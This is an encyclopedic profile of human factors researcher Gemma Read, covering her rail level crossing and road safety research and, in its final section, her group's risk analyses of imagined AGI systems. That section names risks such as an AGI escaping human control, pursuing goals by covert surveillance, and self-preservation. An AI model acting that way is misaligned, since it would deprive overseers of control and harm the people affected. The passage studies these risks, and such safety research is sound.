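# Gemma Read: human factors research from transport safety to the risks of artificial general intelligence

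## Training, posts and collaborators

Gemma Read is an Australian researcher in human factors and ergonomics, the study of how people interact with technology, tasks and organisations, which aims to improve safety, performance and wellbeing. She is professor of psychology at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland and directs its Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science, according to her current UniSC staff profile, *Gemma Read*. Most of her work concerns transport safety, especially at railway level crossings, where a road crosses the tracks at the same height. Since the end of 2020 she has also worked, under a shared research grant, on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed human ability across many kinds of task.

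### Human factors and the systems approach

In *Humanity, system and safety*, an interview in Flight Safety Australia, Read described human factors as working out what people can and cannot do, then designing technology and organisations to suit. Some practitioners concentrate on the individual at the controls, but Read's group prefers to study the whole system, which she defines as several components working together towards an outcome. In a sociotechnical system, such as a railway or a hospital, those components include people and organisations as well as equipment. Sociotechnical systems theory goes back to studies of British coal mines in the 1950s. Its main principle is to design the social and technical parts together, so that the system can adapt when commercial pressure rises or something unexpected happens.

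Read often explains the approach with a crash. In 2007 a semi-trailer truck ran into a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, in northern Victoria, killing eleven of the train's passengers. The crossing had flashing lights but no boom gates. The driver had taken the same route at about the same time once a week for seven years and had never seen the lights flashing. That day he was running late and reached the crossing at the same time as the train. Read points out that people cannot take in everything in front of them, so they look for what they expect to see. The driver had good reason to expect an empty line, and by her account he did not perceive that the lights were flashing. Prosecutors charged him with culpable driving causing death, but a jury acquitted him.

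Systems thinking explains safety and accidents by the interactions across a whole system, from roadside equipment up to government. An investigator who looks only at the driver can blame inattention and recommend telling drivers to pay attention, but a systems investigator also asks why the Kerang crossing had no barrier. Read says in the interview that research suggests a moving boom makes the warning more conspicuous. But boom gates at every crossing can cost more than the authorities can afford, according to UniSC's *A Systems Approach to Reducing Trauma at Rail Level Crossings*, so people have to rank the crossings and set a budget. Systems thinking includes those decisions in the explanation. Kerang is not an isolated case. Between 2014 and 2022, 322 collisions at Australian level crossings killed 39 people and seriously injured 49, according to a 2025 report by Read and three colleagues,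 which has an abstract on UniSC's *Professor Gemma Read RP*.

*Behaviour by design*, a presentation on level crossings by Read, Liddell and colleagues (2022), states that human error "is a consequence not a cause". Taken literally, that is too strong, and it fits poorly with the earlier study of the Kerang crash that Read wrote with Paul Salmon, Neville Stanton and Michael Lenné. In the abstract of that 2013 paper, available through Research Link Australia, they name a "looked-but-failed-to-see" error as the primary cause of the crash, and then identify factors across the system that shaped it. An error can be both the effect of a driver's long experience and the cause of a collision. The slogan makes better sense as advice about where an investigation should stop. Read argues in the interview that investigators who stop at human error have not learnt much, because another person in the same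 situation would probably make the same decision at some point, and that workers who expect blame are less likely to speak up about near misses.

A 2012 study of rail accidents by Read and colleagues gives the first of those points some support. Two coders independently analysed each of 96 investigation reports on Australian accidents and incidents between 1999 and 2008. Slips in practised actions tended to go with the demands of the task, mistaken decisions with gaps in knowledge or training, and rule-breaking with the social environment. So even deliberate violations were associated with conditions that an organisation might change. But the coders could only find what the original investigators had chosen to record, so part of the pattern may come from the investigators' habits.

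### From transport regulation to a university centre

Read took her first degrees, in law and behavioural science, at La Trobe University in Melbourne, and then a postgraduate diploma in psychology at Monash University. She has worked in transport human factors since 2006, in academic and government roles, according to UniSC's *Associate Professor Gemma Read*, an older version of her staff profile. Her government work was at Transport Safety Victoria, where she first came across human factors, she told Flight Safety Australia. According to an author note on the bookseller Hoepli's site, her experience up to about 2018 was mostly in transport safety regulation. Her academic roles were at Monash and then at the Sunshine Coast. In 2009 she won the Australian Psychological Society's prize at Monash and a Women in Transport scholarship from the Victorian Department of Transport, which suggests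 that she was already working in the transport sector while studying for the diploma.

From 2011 to 2014 Read held an Australian Postgraduate Award (Industry), an Australian Research Council doctoral scholarship for research with partners outside the university. She joined Lenné's human factors group at Monash's Accident Research Centre as a student. The group was then running a five-year project on level crossings, which Monash University's *Application of contemporary systems-based methods to reduce trauma at rail level crossings* dates from July 2010 to July 2015. Transport Safety Victoria, the agency where Read had begun her career, contributed A$100,000 to the project.

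In 2015, Read received her PhD, on a toolkit for turning one kind of systems analysis into designs, and the Accident Research Centre's medal for the best doctoral thesis. In 2014, she won the Monash Injury Research Institute's competition for explaining a thesis in three minutes.

Read most likely moved to Queensland in 2015. *Designing a ticket to ride with cognitive work analysis*, which Read, Salmon and colleagues published in March 2015, still lists Read at Monash. *When paradigms collide at the road rail interface*, published with Salmon and Lenné in March 2016, lists Read at the University of the Sunshine Coast. The Monash group had already begun to break up. Salmon had gone to the Sunshine Coast, and in late 2014 Lenné took an industry post as chief scientific officer for human factors at Seeing Machines, according to the author notes on AbeBooks for a book on level crossings that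 all three co-wrote.

Read joined the University of the Sunshine Coast as a research fellow and later became a senior research fellow. The university gave her its medal for early-career research in 2017 and another early-career award in 2018. More important for her later work was the Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, a competitive national fellowship that she held from February 2018 to March 2021. The Australian Research Council's *Grant Award View* (2018) lists its value as A$361,996 and its subject as the safe introduction of autonomous vehicles. Read planned to combine human factors methods with computer simulation to find out how new risks might emerge when self-driving vehicles share the road with people. The university's announcement, *Research projects gain $1.7m in Federal funds*, mentions pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and drivers. A pedestrian at the kerb, for instance,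 can often tell from a driver's face whether it is safe to step out, but can't do this when the driver's seat is empty.

For the fellowship, Read had to anticipate crashes in a mixture of traffic that hardly existed yet, and to propose policy and regulation before they happened. Accident investigation, by contrast, works backwards from a crash. The AGI research also involves anticipating harm, but with far less to go on, since in 2018 there were at least prototype vehicles to examine. The grant for the AGI work began in December 2020, a few months before the fellowship ended.

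Read became co-director of the centre and then its director, though the exact dates are unclear. Both appointments came after November 2021, when Salmon was still director and Sunshine Coast News (2021) reported on a research award he had won. An earlier version of UniSC's *Associate Professor Gemma Read* lists her as co-director. Throughout this period she also led the transport and infrastructure theme, which UniSC's *Transport and Infrastructure* calls the centre's flagship. The theme's equipment includes a driving simulator and an instrumented car for recording how people drive on real roads. UniSC's *Road safety and visual experience* still called her an associate professor on 31 October 2025, when it announced a road safety grant of more than A$557,000. She had become a professor by the second half of 2026.

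The centre has also changed its name. In 2014 Salmon's group at the university was called University of the Sunshine Coast Accident Research. It then became the Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems, the name on most of the relevant papers, and by October 2025 it was the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science. That last change probably came in 2025, because the interview Read gave to Flight Safety Australia soon after the psychologist James Reason died in February of that year still has the previous name. Read's listed research interests still include accident analysis and the systems approach to design.

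### Paul Salmon and Neville Stanton

Salmon, who created the centre, came to the field from sports science. He took a master's degree in applied ergonomics at Sunderland and a doctorate at Brunel University, according to UniSC's *Professor Paul Salmon*. Stanton supervised the doctorate. The two had published together by 2006, when *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) set out a theory that Salmon then took up in his thesis, *Distributed Situation Awareness* (2008).

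Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. Stanton and Salmon treated it as spread over a whole system, whereas psychologists had mostly treated it as something in one person's head. In their view, no single person needs to know everything as long as the right information reaches the right place in time. At a level crossing, for example, equipment on the track detects the train, the lights relay a warning, the train driver can see the road ahead, and the motorist has only the lights and whatever is visible down the line. At Kerang, the information was in the system but did not get from the lights to the truck driver. This finding suggests different repairs from a finding that the driver was careless.

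Salmon brought this theory to the joint work, along with a habit of applying safety methods in fields where nobody had tried them. His grants and prizes cover injuries in outdoor recreation, workplace accidents, hospitals and sport. In 2016 he and Stanton were among the investigators on a grant of A$426,600 to study illegal markets on the dark net. The team took a method for identifying what a system needs to work and used it to find ways to disrupt those markets. A paper from that research won a cybersecurity prize at the 2019 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in the United States. This range of work makes the group's move to AGI look less surprising.

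Stanton is emeritus professor of human factors in transport at the University of Southampton, and chartered as a psychologist and an ergonomist. His main contribution has been human factors methods, which he has spent much of his career developing and testing for validity, as University of Southampton's *Emeritus Professor Neville Stanton* describes. He created or co-created several of the techniques that Read and Salmon later applied to imagined AI systems. His experiments on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front, contributed to the first commercial version, in Jaguar cars. After the Ladbroke Grove rail accident, he gave expert evidence for Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, on how the signaller and the train driver had behaved. He also influenced Read through Dan Jenkins, a co-author of her 2015 ticketing paper, whom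 University of Southampton's *Professor Neville Stanton* lists among his doctoral students.

Read and Salmon were working together by 2012, when both were at Monash. That October they and Lenné presented *From work analysis to work design* (2012) at a conference in Boston. In November an early version of the Kerang analysis won the best paper award at an aviation psychology symposium in Sydney. Salmon lists it as a best paper award, and Read lists a co-author's prize from what appears to be the same meeting. The collaboration with Stanton dates from the same period. He was a partner investigator on the level crossing project and a co-author of the 2013 Kerang paper. He also co-wrote Read and Salmon's *Designing sociotechnical systems with cognitive work analysis*, which came out in late 2014 while Read was finishing her doctorate.

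In 2019 the level crossing research won the William Floyd Award from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. The award is good evidence that other specialists think well of the work, but data from rebuilt crossings would be needed to tell whether it reduces crashes.

Stanton trained Salmon, Salmon began working with Read when she was a student, and all three have developed methods that they use in each other's studies. Agreement among their papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate laboratories. They do publish results that count against them. For example, the 2016 paper by Read and colleagues includes expert ratings in which her doctoral toolkit had only limited success. But most of the checking has been done by members of the group or people they invited.

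The partnership continues, with the seniority partly reversed. Read now runs the centre that Salmon created, and Salmon is its deputy director, according to UniSC's *Professor Paul Salmon RP*. All three are investigators on an Australian Research Council project on how safety in road transport shifts over time, which began in June 2026. Read and Salmon also share a national grant on AI in clinical decisions.

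## Methods for analysing and redesigning transport systems

Cognitive work analysis is a framework for modelling a system's purpose and the constraints on the people in it. Applying it to a level crossing can produce a detailed account of how the crossing works but leave the analyst with little idea how to build a better one. In her doctoral thesis, *Extension and application of cognitive work analysis to improve pedestrian safety* (2015), Read developed a method for turning the analysis into a design and tested it on pedestrian safety at level crossings.

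### From analysis to design

Cognitive work analysis models what a system allows people to do, whereas most methods for studying work either prescribe how people should do a job or describe how they actually do it. A pedestrian facing a closed gate can wait, walk round by the road or pull open the emergency exit, and the analyst has to consider all of these, regardless of the rules. Read, Salmon and colleagues set out the framework's five phases in *Extracting Design Information from the Outputs of Systems Analysis*. The first, work domain analysis, links the system's purposes to its functions and physical objects. The next four cover the tasks and decisions, the strategies for carrying them out, the division of work between people and machines, and the skills each person needs.

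Analysts had already used cognitive work analysis on nuclear power, air traffic control and military command. But the guidance on design mostly concerned displays and interfaces, and gave little help with designing teams, procedures or training courses. Read, Salmon and Lenne concluded that practitioners would benefit from an additional design approach (*Cognitive work analysis and design*, 2015). Read, Salmon and Stanton then surveyed practitioners and compared their practices with an ideal process drawn from the literature.

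Much of that ideal came from sociotechnical systems theory, whose main principle is joint optimisation, or designing the social and technical parts of a system together. Its values include seeing people as assets, where a safety engineer might see sources of failure, and technology as a tool to help them. *Come back sociotechnical systems theory, all is forgiven* (2015), a paper in a civil engineering journal, argues that human adaptability could make systems more resilient if it is designed jointly with the engineering.

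With Read's toolkit, analysts record each insight and how they reached it as they work through the five phases. They label each insight as an assumption built into the system, a leverage point where a small change might have large effects, a metaphor, a feature for a scenario, or a design solution. They then use these notes to prepare workshops in which users and other stakeholders produce the designs.

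The first trial was on a smartcard ticketing system that an Australian state had introduced to heavy public criticism. The team interviewed two experts and six passengers. One expert thought the designers should have trusted passengers far more, and several passengers stressed that they wanted to travel with a valid ticket. Yet the team's diagram of the system linked infringement paperwork, through enforcement, to the government's purpose of collecting revenue. The team recorded an assumption that passengers do not want to pay. It also noticed that passengers have the most spare time during the journey, when they had no equipment for checking or topping up a card.

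A good designer might have thought of mobile top-ups without this method. Its more distinctive benefit is that someone can later trace a design feature back to the evidence behind it. Read and colleagues reported promising early evaluations of the ticketing work, and Read revised the toolkit before trying it on level crossings.

### A level crossing from purpose to hardware

Work domain analysis produces a diagram called an abstraction hierarchy, which has five levels. In *Evaluating Design Hypotheses for Rail Level Crossings*, Read, Salmon and colleagues drew one for pedestrian crossings in Melbourne and traced a single chain through it. The chain starts with a purpose, protecting road users, followed by a measure of success, minimising trauma and injuries. Next come a function, alerting people to a train, and a process, giving an audible warning. At the bottom is the object that gives the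 warning, the train's horn. A reader can follow the chain down to see how the crossing protects people, or up to see why the horn is there.

The diagram is useful for redesign because several objects can serve the same function. Once a designer has separated "alert people to a train" from the horn, they can consider what else could alert people. *More than meets the eye*, a wider analysis by Salmon, Lenne and colleagues, found opportunities well away from the crossing, including warnings inside vehicles, better data systems and changes to design standards.

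Read and colleagues took the links in their diagram from engineering standards, legislation and expert advice, so the diagram showed what designers intended. To find out what people did, they watched 333 pedestrians and 37 cyclists over about 30 hours at seven Melbourne crossings, all from a list of the 20 crossings with the most pedestrian incidents. The observers sat in signal boxes or parked cars so that their presence would not change people's behaviour.

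| Object | What designers expected | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Warning bells | People approaching will stop | 4 stopped, 17 slowed down, 42 sped up on the approach |
| Closed gate | People will stop at it | 56 stopped, 31 walked around it |
| Emergency gate | People will use it only to get out | 25 pushed it open to get out, 14 pulled it open to get in |
| Sign asking cyclists to dismount | Cyclists will get off | 4 dismounted, 37 rode across |

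The bells start several seconds before the gates close, so a pedestrian who hurries may get through. Next to a station, they may also mean that the pedestrian's own train is coming. At least 42 people seem to have hurried because of the warning, but the share who did so is unclear because the observers did not record people who kept the same pace.

One crossing had a latch to stop people opening the emergency gate from outside. Nobody there entered through the gate, but three people avoided the pedestrian crossing and were on the road when the warnings began. Three is a small number, and the observers could not know what these people would have done without the latch. Still, it shows why the team wanted to assess the whole crossing, since a fix at the gate may move people to the road.

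Read and colleagues saw people lean on barriers, push at moving gates and duck under rising booms, so they also suggested giving pedestrians better places to wait and more sense of control. They had much less evidence for their suggestion of more pedestrian mazes (fenced zigzag paths) to discourage cycling. Only three cyclists approached the maze. The paper's results table lists none riding through it, but the discussion describes one doing so very slowly.

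The numbers depend heavily on one observer. Two observers both coded 28 of the pedestrians and agreed on 93% of their judgements, and then a single observer coded the rest. But the team counted it as agreement when both observers left a box blank, and many of the boxes were blank. With about 48 judgements per pedestrian, 93% agreement still means roughly three disagreements per pedestrian.

Two other studies looked at what pedestrians were thinking. In *An explorative analysis of pedestrian situation awareness at rail level crossings* (2015), fifteen people wearing video glasses walked a set route across two crossings while saying their thoughts aloud. In *Walking the line*, Read, Salmon and colleagues applied cognitive work analysis to pedestrians' decisions and concluded that time, effort and social pressure shape those decisions, which fits with pedestrians hurrying when the bells ring.

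Read then used the toolkit to design new crossings. Read, Salmon and Lenne had already judged in *Using cognitive work analysis and the sociotechnical systems approach* that existing crossings do not fit sociotechnical values. Human factors experts rated the new designs as more effective than the existing crossing, but the designs still did not fully fit those values. Read concluded in her thesis that sociotechnical theory may be the wrong design philosophy for public safety, though she thought combining its ideas with ordinary safety management could still improve performance.

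A plausible reason for the mismatch is that the theory was developed in workplaces, where an employer can train and consult a known group of people. Anyone can walk onto a level crossing, including a child or someone who is drunk, and if the design gives people freedom to adapt, they can use it to duck under the boom. The experts' preference for the new designs is encouraging, but they were judging crossings that did not yet exist.

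### The argument against "human error"

The crossing studies attribute hurrying when the bells sound partly to the design of the crossing. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument beyond crossings. It reviews about 60 years of research on human error and concludes that the discipline should move beyond human error and study how systems fail.

The history of these methods includes work on the B-17, an American bomber of the Second World War. Its pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis joined the air force's medical laboratory and found that the two controls were identical and next to each other. Telling the pilots to concentrate would have been a poor remedy. Chapanis instead fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other, and the mistake virtually disappeared.

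Read and colleagues argue that an action can be called an error only after somebody has decided what the correct action was, and that people at work act on local knowledge without seeing the whole system. Safety agencies and researchers nonetheless attribute between 50% and 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry, and the US road safety agency assigns 94% of road crashes to the driver. Such figures encourage governments and companies to punish people or replace them with automation. Yet accidents continue, and Read and colleagues point out that the decline in accident rates has levelled off in aviation, road and rail in many richer countries.

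Their boldest claim is that an accident can happen with no underlying error. Everyone can do their job normally, under the usual pressure to save time and money, while the system drifts past the limit of safe operation. They cite an analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation worked against its pilots in two fatal crashes. According to that analysis, organisations can carry out decisions that none of their members truly want.

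I find some of this more persuasive than the rest. The levelling off in accident rates is weak evidence, because rates would flatten once the easiest improvements had been made, whatever theory people held.

Whether there was "no error" also depends on whose decisions one examines, since a critic could call a bad certification decision a regulator's error. And Chapanis found his remedy by studying exactly which mistake the pilots made. Read and colleagues accept that error methods are useful for spotting possible mistakes and suggesting remedies, but are more doubtful about attempts to calculate how likely each mistake is. None of the error methods they reviewed, however, analyses the whole system.

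Read discussed the paper with safety managers in mind in *Human Factors, Error, Blame & Systems Thinking, with A/Prof Gemma Read*, an episode of the Safety On Tap podcast. The wider audience matters to the argument because, according to the paper, systems thinking has yet to reach the media or the courts.

### AcciMap and trains that pass stop signals

AcciMap is a diagram for finding causes of an accident beyond the person at the controls. The analyst reads an investigation report, identifies every factor that contributed to the accident, and places each at a level of the system. The levels run from government at the top, through regulators, company management, supervisors, and physical processes and the actions of the people involved, to equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The analyst then draws lines between factors that influenced one another. An AcciMap of the Kerang crash would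 put the missing boom gate at the bottom level, the driver's failure to perceive the lights one level above it, and decisions about which crossings to upgrade near the top.

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident* (2019), a review of 73 studies in fields including aviation, shipping, rail and mining, found more factors at the lower system levels, which cover equipment, staff and operating processes. One might expect a more even spread if accidents come from whole systems. A 2026 review by Read and colleagues of 84 sources on technology-facilitated partner abuse (abstract on UniSC's profile of Read) also found more factors at the lower levels.

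This could mean that most of what goes wrong happens close to the event, or that investigators mostly look there. Since such different subjects give the same pattern, the habits of the people who study them are a plausible explanation. But any harmful event has many immediate details and fewer policies behind it, so the pattern might appear even if every investigator were thorough. *The good, the bad, and the lost* (Naweed, Evans and colleagues, including Read and Salmon, 2026) used AcciMaps to combine investigations of trains that had passed stop signals. Like the 2012 study of Australian rail accidents, this meta-analysis depends on what the investigators chose to record.

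Counting factors also does little to show their importance. In a New Zealand case described in TAIC's *Train passes two stop signals exposes nationwide rail safety issue*, the driver expected a clear track, used a personal phone, missed radio calls and misread the signals. The investigators also found that the rail system had no reliable backstop for when a driver passes a stop signal. A tally would assign four factors to the driver and one to the system, but a backstop would also protect against other drivers' mistakes.

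The investigators' habits probably explain much of the tilt towards the lower levels, but a count of factors cannot show how much. A better test would give the same incidents to separate teams, some with a wide remit and some with a narrow one, and compare their findings. Without such a comparison, the systems view is hard to test with investigation reports, because its supporters can count factors high in the system as evidence for it and attribute factors near the driver to narrow investigations.

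### STAMP and new technology on Australian roads

AcciMap works back from an accident, whereas Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) can also describe a system before anything has gone wrong. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst first lists everyone who shares responsibility for safety, from international bodies and parliaments down to drivers. The analyst then draws the controls that each level imposes on those below, such as laws, standards and training, and the feedback that lower levels send up, such as crash reports and complaints. The analyst can then look for controls that nobody exercises, or for information that arrives late or never.

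In *Who is in control of road safety*, Salmon and Read used STAMP to model Queensland's roads and found fewer formal controls than in other safety-critical industries. Read and colleagues extended that model to all of Australia in *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (2023) to ask whether the country could safely introduce technologies such as highly automated vehicles and cameras that detect drivers using phones.

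The researchers drafted the model in three two-hour workshops, and ten outside specialists checked it in a fourth. To find gaps, three of the authors went through the specialists' comments, compared the model with published ones for aviation, rail, construction and military missile simulation, and added points from their own research.

On the operations side alone, the finished model has 33 actors at a middle level made up of government agencies, industry associations, user groups, courts and universities. The team still found important jobs that nobody was doing. Australia had no independent road safety regulator, and its transport safety investigator could examine aviation, rail and shipping accidents but not road crashes. If a manufacturer found that an automated car's cameras recognised objects poorly in some weather, no process required it to tell governments, retailers or buyers.

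There were also gaps in feedback. No agency could systematically track how people change their behaviour as new technology arrives. For example, cyclists might learn that automated cars always stop for them, then pull out in front of a car with a human driver. The authors suggest using AI to classify road users' behaviour on a large scale, but acknowledge that this would raise privacy problems.

The finding that there is no duty to share known weaknesses is convincing, because it is easy to see how harm could follow. The comparison with other industries needs more care, because a control that works in aviation, with its licensed professionals, may do less on a public road. The study also did not estimate how many crashes each new control would prevent. The authors warn that a large protective structure can be ineffective, so adding controls does not in itself improve safety. In 2026 Samantha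 Jackson, Read and Salmon used STAMP similarly to study drones, and found gaps at every level of Australia's safety system.

### Combining the methods, and their limits

An abstraction hierarchy shows what a crossing has to do but not which official is responsible. A STAMP model identifies the official but leaves out pedestrian behaviour, such as running when the bell sounds. Salmon and Read therefore argue for a many-model approach, which applies several systems methods to the same problem. They tested it on road trauma by extracting the main insights from five analyses, each made with a different method, and checking whether the insights conflicted. They found that the insights were compatible and that each method made up for weaknesses in the others.

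That is a good reason not to rely on one diagram, but a weaker reason to believe what the diagrams show, because the methods share many assumptions about how systems work and could all be wrong together. Using five methods also takes more work than using one, and practitioners already find a single method demanding. Read and her colleagues have responded by providing more structure. Read's toolkit supplies templates, and Read, Salmon and Lenne used set questions to draw design ideas from an analysis of level crossings in *Applying the prompt questions from the Cognitive Work Analysis Design Toolkit*. In 2025 Read joined a project to automate traffic counts at crossings, which could spare observers some of the hours they spend in signal boxes.

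Reliability and validity are harder to establish, because two analysts can read the same report and draw different AcciMaps, and there is no correct diagram to check them against. For the road technology model, the authors respond that their ten specialists, though few, were highly experienced and came from across government, research and industry. This is a fair defence of the model as a description of who does what, but experience with older technology is only a limited guide to whether the gaps they listed are the ones that will lead to harm.

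There is also a gap between research and practice. Investigators under time pressure may have little use for a method that takes weeks to learn, even a sound one. TRL's *Systems Thinking in Transport Safety*, a guide for Britain's transport department, takes a gentler approach, explaining feedback and system boundaries through past disasters and leaving the formal tools to the end of each chapter.

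## Applying the methods to imagined AGI systems

Because nobody had experience with an AGI system when Read and her colleagues began studying the subject, they write a detailed description of a future system, which they call an envisioned world, and look for risks in that description. Ten outside specialists could compare Read's earlier model of new technology on Australian roads with their own experience, a check that was not available for AGI.

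### How Read came to the subject

Salmon started this work without Read. His co-authors were Tony Carden, then also at the University of the Sunshine Coast, and Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida. They presented *Humanising non-human systems* at an Australian ergonomics conference in November 2019 (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2019). In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021), they argued more fully that a discipline devoted to human health and wellbeing should help to design and run AGI systems. They considered what fifteen categories of human factors method could add to the design of Prometheus, a hypothetical AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that every category could contribute, though some methods would need extending. This is a useful survey of the options, but it was done by specialists judging their own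 methods.

By then Salmon had a grant of A$460,522 to lead a three-year project, according to the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing AI risks and reducing methane from cows*. The project aimed to forecast the risks of AGI and identify the controls needed, and it ran from December 2020 to December 2023, according to the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Projects*. Read's first publication on the subject came out in the month the grant began. She had probably started earlier, since a literature review she co-wrote as second author used a database search from August 2020.

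That first publication was an article for general readers that Read wrote for The Conversation with Salmon, Jason Thompson, Scott McLean and Carden. They imagined replacing Santa Claus with "SantaNet", an AGI whose goal is to deliver gifts to all the world's deserving children in one night. To find out who deserves a gift, SantaNet might put every child under covert surveillance. It might then raise the standard for good behaviour so that it has fewer gifts to deliver. It might also clash with authorities that close their airspace to its drones. These problems come from a goal that leaves out most of what people care about, not from any wish to harm children. The article credits this idea partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AGI that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. SantaNet illustrates the argument well but adds no evidence for it.

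The team's definition of AGI varies. The literature review uses the term for non-human agents with human-level intelligence or above. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* adds that such systems will improve themselves, take on tasks they weren't designed for, and even have "thoughts, worries, feelings". The SantaNet article describes abilities far beyond those of humans. The difference matters for a risk assessment because experienced engineers could probably supervise a machine about as capable as themselves, but might not understand what a far more capable one was doing.

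The university's project page also sets out three families of risk control:

- controls on the people who design and develop AGI, so that they create safe systems
- controls inside the AGI, such as common sense, morals and decision rules
- controls in the wider system where the AGI operates, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure.

For an AGI that ran traffic lights, a law could require its developer to test it before release, a built-in rule could rank lives above journey times, and road staff could keep a manual switch for each junction. Human factors research has most experience with the wider system. The controls inside the AGI are harder to design, because people can call morals a control without knowing how to build them in.

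### A review of sixteen articles

In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) examined how much formal research on AGI risk existed. They searched three databases and found 136 records, including 39 duplicates. Screening left 11 articles, and they found another five in the reference lists of those articles.

Eight of the sixteen were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing standards or law, and one surveyed public opinion. Only three described what the AGI would do, and for one of those the review's entry is just "Malicious AI". The authors consider this a serious weakness, because most risk assessment methods need at least a description of the tasks and goals involved. An analyst can't work out how a system might fail without knowing what it is for. This is why the team went on to invent particular AGI systems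 in such detail.

The review sorts the risks into six categories:

- an AGI removing itself from human control
- unsafe goals
- unsafe development, especially in a race to be first
- poor ethics and values
- inadequate management
- threats to humanity's existence.

The categories overlap, since an AGI with an unsafe goal may escape control and then threaten everyone. They work better as a checklist than as a theory of how harm occurs. The MIT AI Risk Repository featured the list in *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (December 2024), part of a series on risk frameworks.

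The finding that there is little research is less secure. The team excluded books, conference proceedings and papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before or without journal review. Much AI research appears only in those places. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work and that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. They defend their focus on peer-reviewed literature by noting that bodies such as the World Health Organization rely on it, so policymakers may not take AGI risk seriously without it.

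That is a reasonable defence for leaving out blogs and unreviewed papers, but not for leaving out the leading computer science conferences, which do review their papers. The search terms narrowed the field further, because each article had to mention AGI, superintelligence or a similar phrase. A study of how an ordinary learning system exploits a badly written goal could bear directly on AGI risk without using those words. The review therefore supports conclusions about journal articles that explicitly discussed AGI as of August 2020, but few about AI safety research as a whole.

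### The combat aircraft

The review found nothing on defence, although an earlier survey by the risk researcher Seth Baum had linked nine of 45 AGI projects to the military. One of the project's two main imagined systems was a fleet of uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. Salmon calls it The Executor in *Paul Matthew Salmon*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute.

In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) analysed the aircraft with a method called Broken Nodes, in which analysts take an abstraction hierarchy and ask what would happen if one of its functions or objects failed. They concluded that the most critical risks came from the AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from it doing its job badly. In *Summoning the demon?*, Read, Salmon and colleagues (2023) reached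 the same conclusion with three methods.

*When tomorrow comes*, the full journal article by Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), groups the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement, which usually means people losing abilities because they depend on machines. Salmon and colleagues think the armed forces' existing design processes can handle most of the performance risks, but they consider goal alignment and super-intelligence new to conventional safety management. That seems right for super-intelligence but overstated for goal alignment, where the new element is that a machine pursues a target at the expense of safety. Companies often do this already, and Read's own work on human error describes organisations drifting into accidents under commercial pressure.

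Salmon is the first author and Read the last on the 2022 paper and the journal article. The university's catalogue lists Read first on the 2023 conference paper, but catalogues don't always keep the printed author order, so this is weak evidence that she led it.

### MILTON and its three networks

The other imagined system is an AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. McLean, King and colleagues (2023) described it in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* and named it MILTON, for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. The state government owns MILTON and gives it four goals: safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. MILTON controls self-driving vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, while a human team of technicians and programmers monitors it. Some people still drive their own cars.

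The team built this world in three online workshops. They first discussed which of today's road management jobs an AGI could take over, then drew an abstraction hierarchy for MILTON, using Read's STAMP model of Australian roads as a source. Six of the eight authors, including Read, then spent two days together turning the material into networks.

For this they used EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which describes a system as three linked networks. Stanton helped to develop the method, and researchers had already applied it to air traffic control and submarine control rooms. MILTON's task network has five main tasks: operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. The social network has 33 agents, which can be people, organisations or machines, such as cyclists, the police, phone apps and MILTON itself. The information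 network has 41 items, such as crash data, road conditions and MILTON's plans.

A network's density measures how tightly it is connected, and is the number of links divided by the number possible. Links have a direction, so each of the five tasks could send information to the four others, for 5 × 4 = 20 possible links. The team drew 15, giving a density of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A high density suggests that trouble in one task will spread quickly to the rest. But the team was judging the links in a system that did not exist, so the figure measures how connected they imagined it to be.

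### Breaking a link

EAST Broken Links, which Stanton and Catherine Harvey introduced in 2017, uses this description to look for risks. Salmon and Stanton had used the method in their dark net project to find ways to make a system fail, but with MILTON the team wanted to know how to keep one working.

The analyst first lists the information that MILTON should send its human controllers, including its behaviour, its plans and the reasons for its decisions. The analyst then supposes that one item, the plans, never arrives. Without it, the controllers can't compare MILTON's plans with what they programmed, so they may lose control of it. The analyst records this as one risk and moves on to the next item. A more ordinary risk arises if MILTON's crash data doesn't reach vehicle manufacturers, who then miss a chance to design safer cars.

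The process produced 141 risks from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents, or 363 in all. A single risk could go into several categories, so the numbers below add up to more than 363.

| Category | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | None listed | 26 | 26 |
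| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Read took part in the modelling workshop and was one of four analysts who worked out which information each link should carry. McLean then broke the links, Salmon checked the results, and then the other authors reviewed them. Read's contribution is therefore clearer in the model of the system than in the list of risks.

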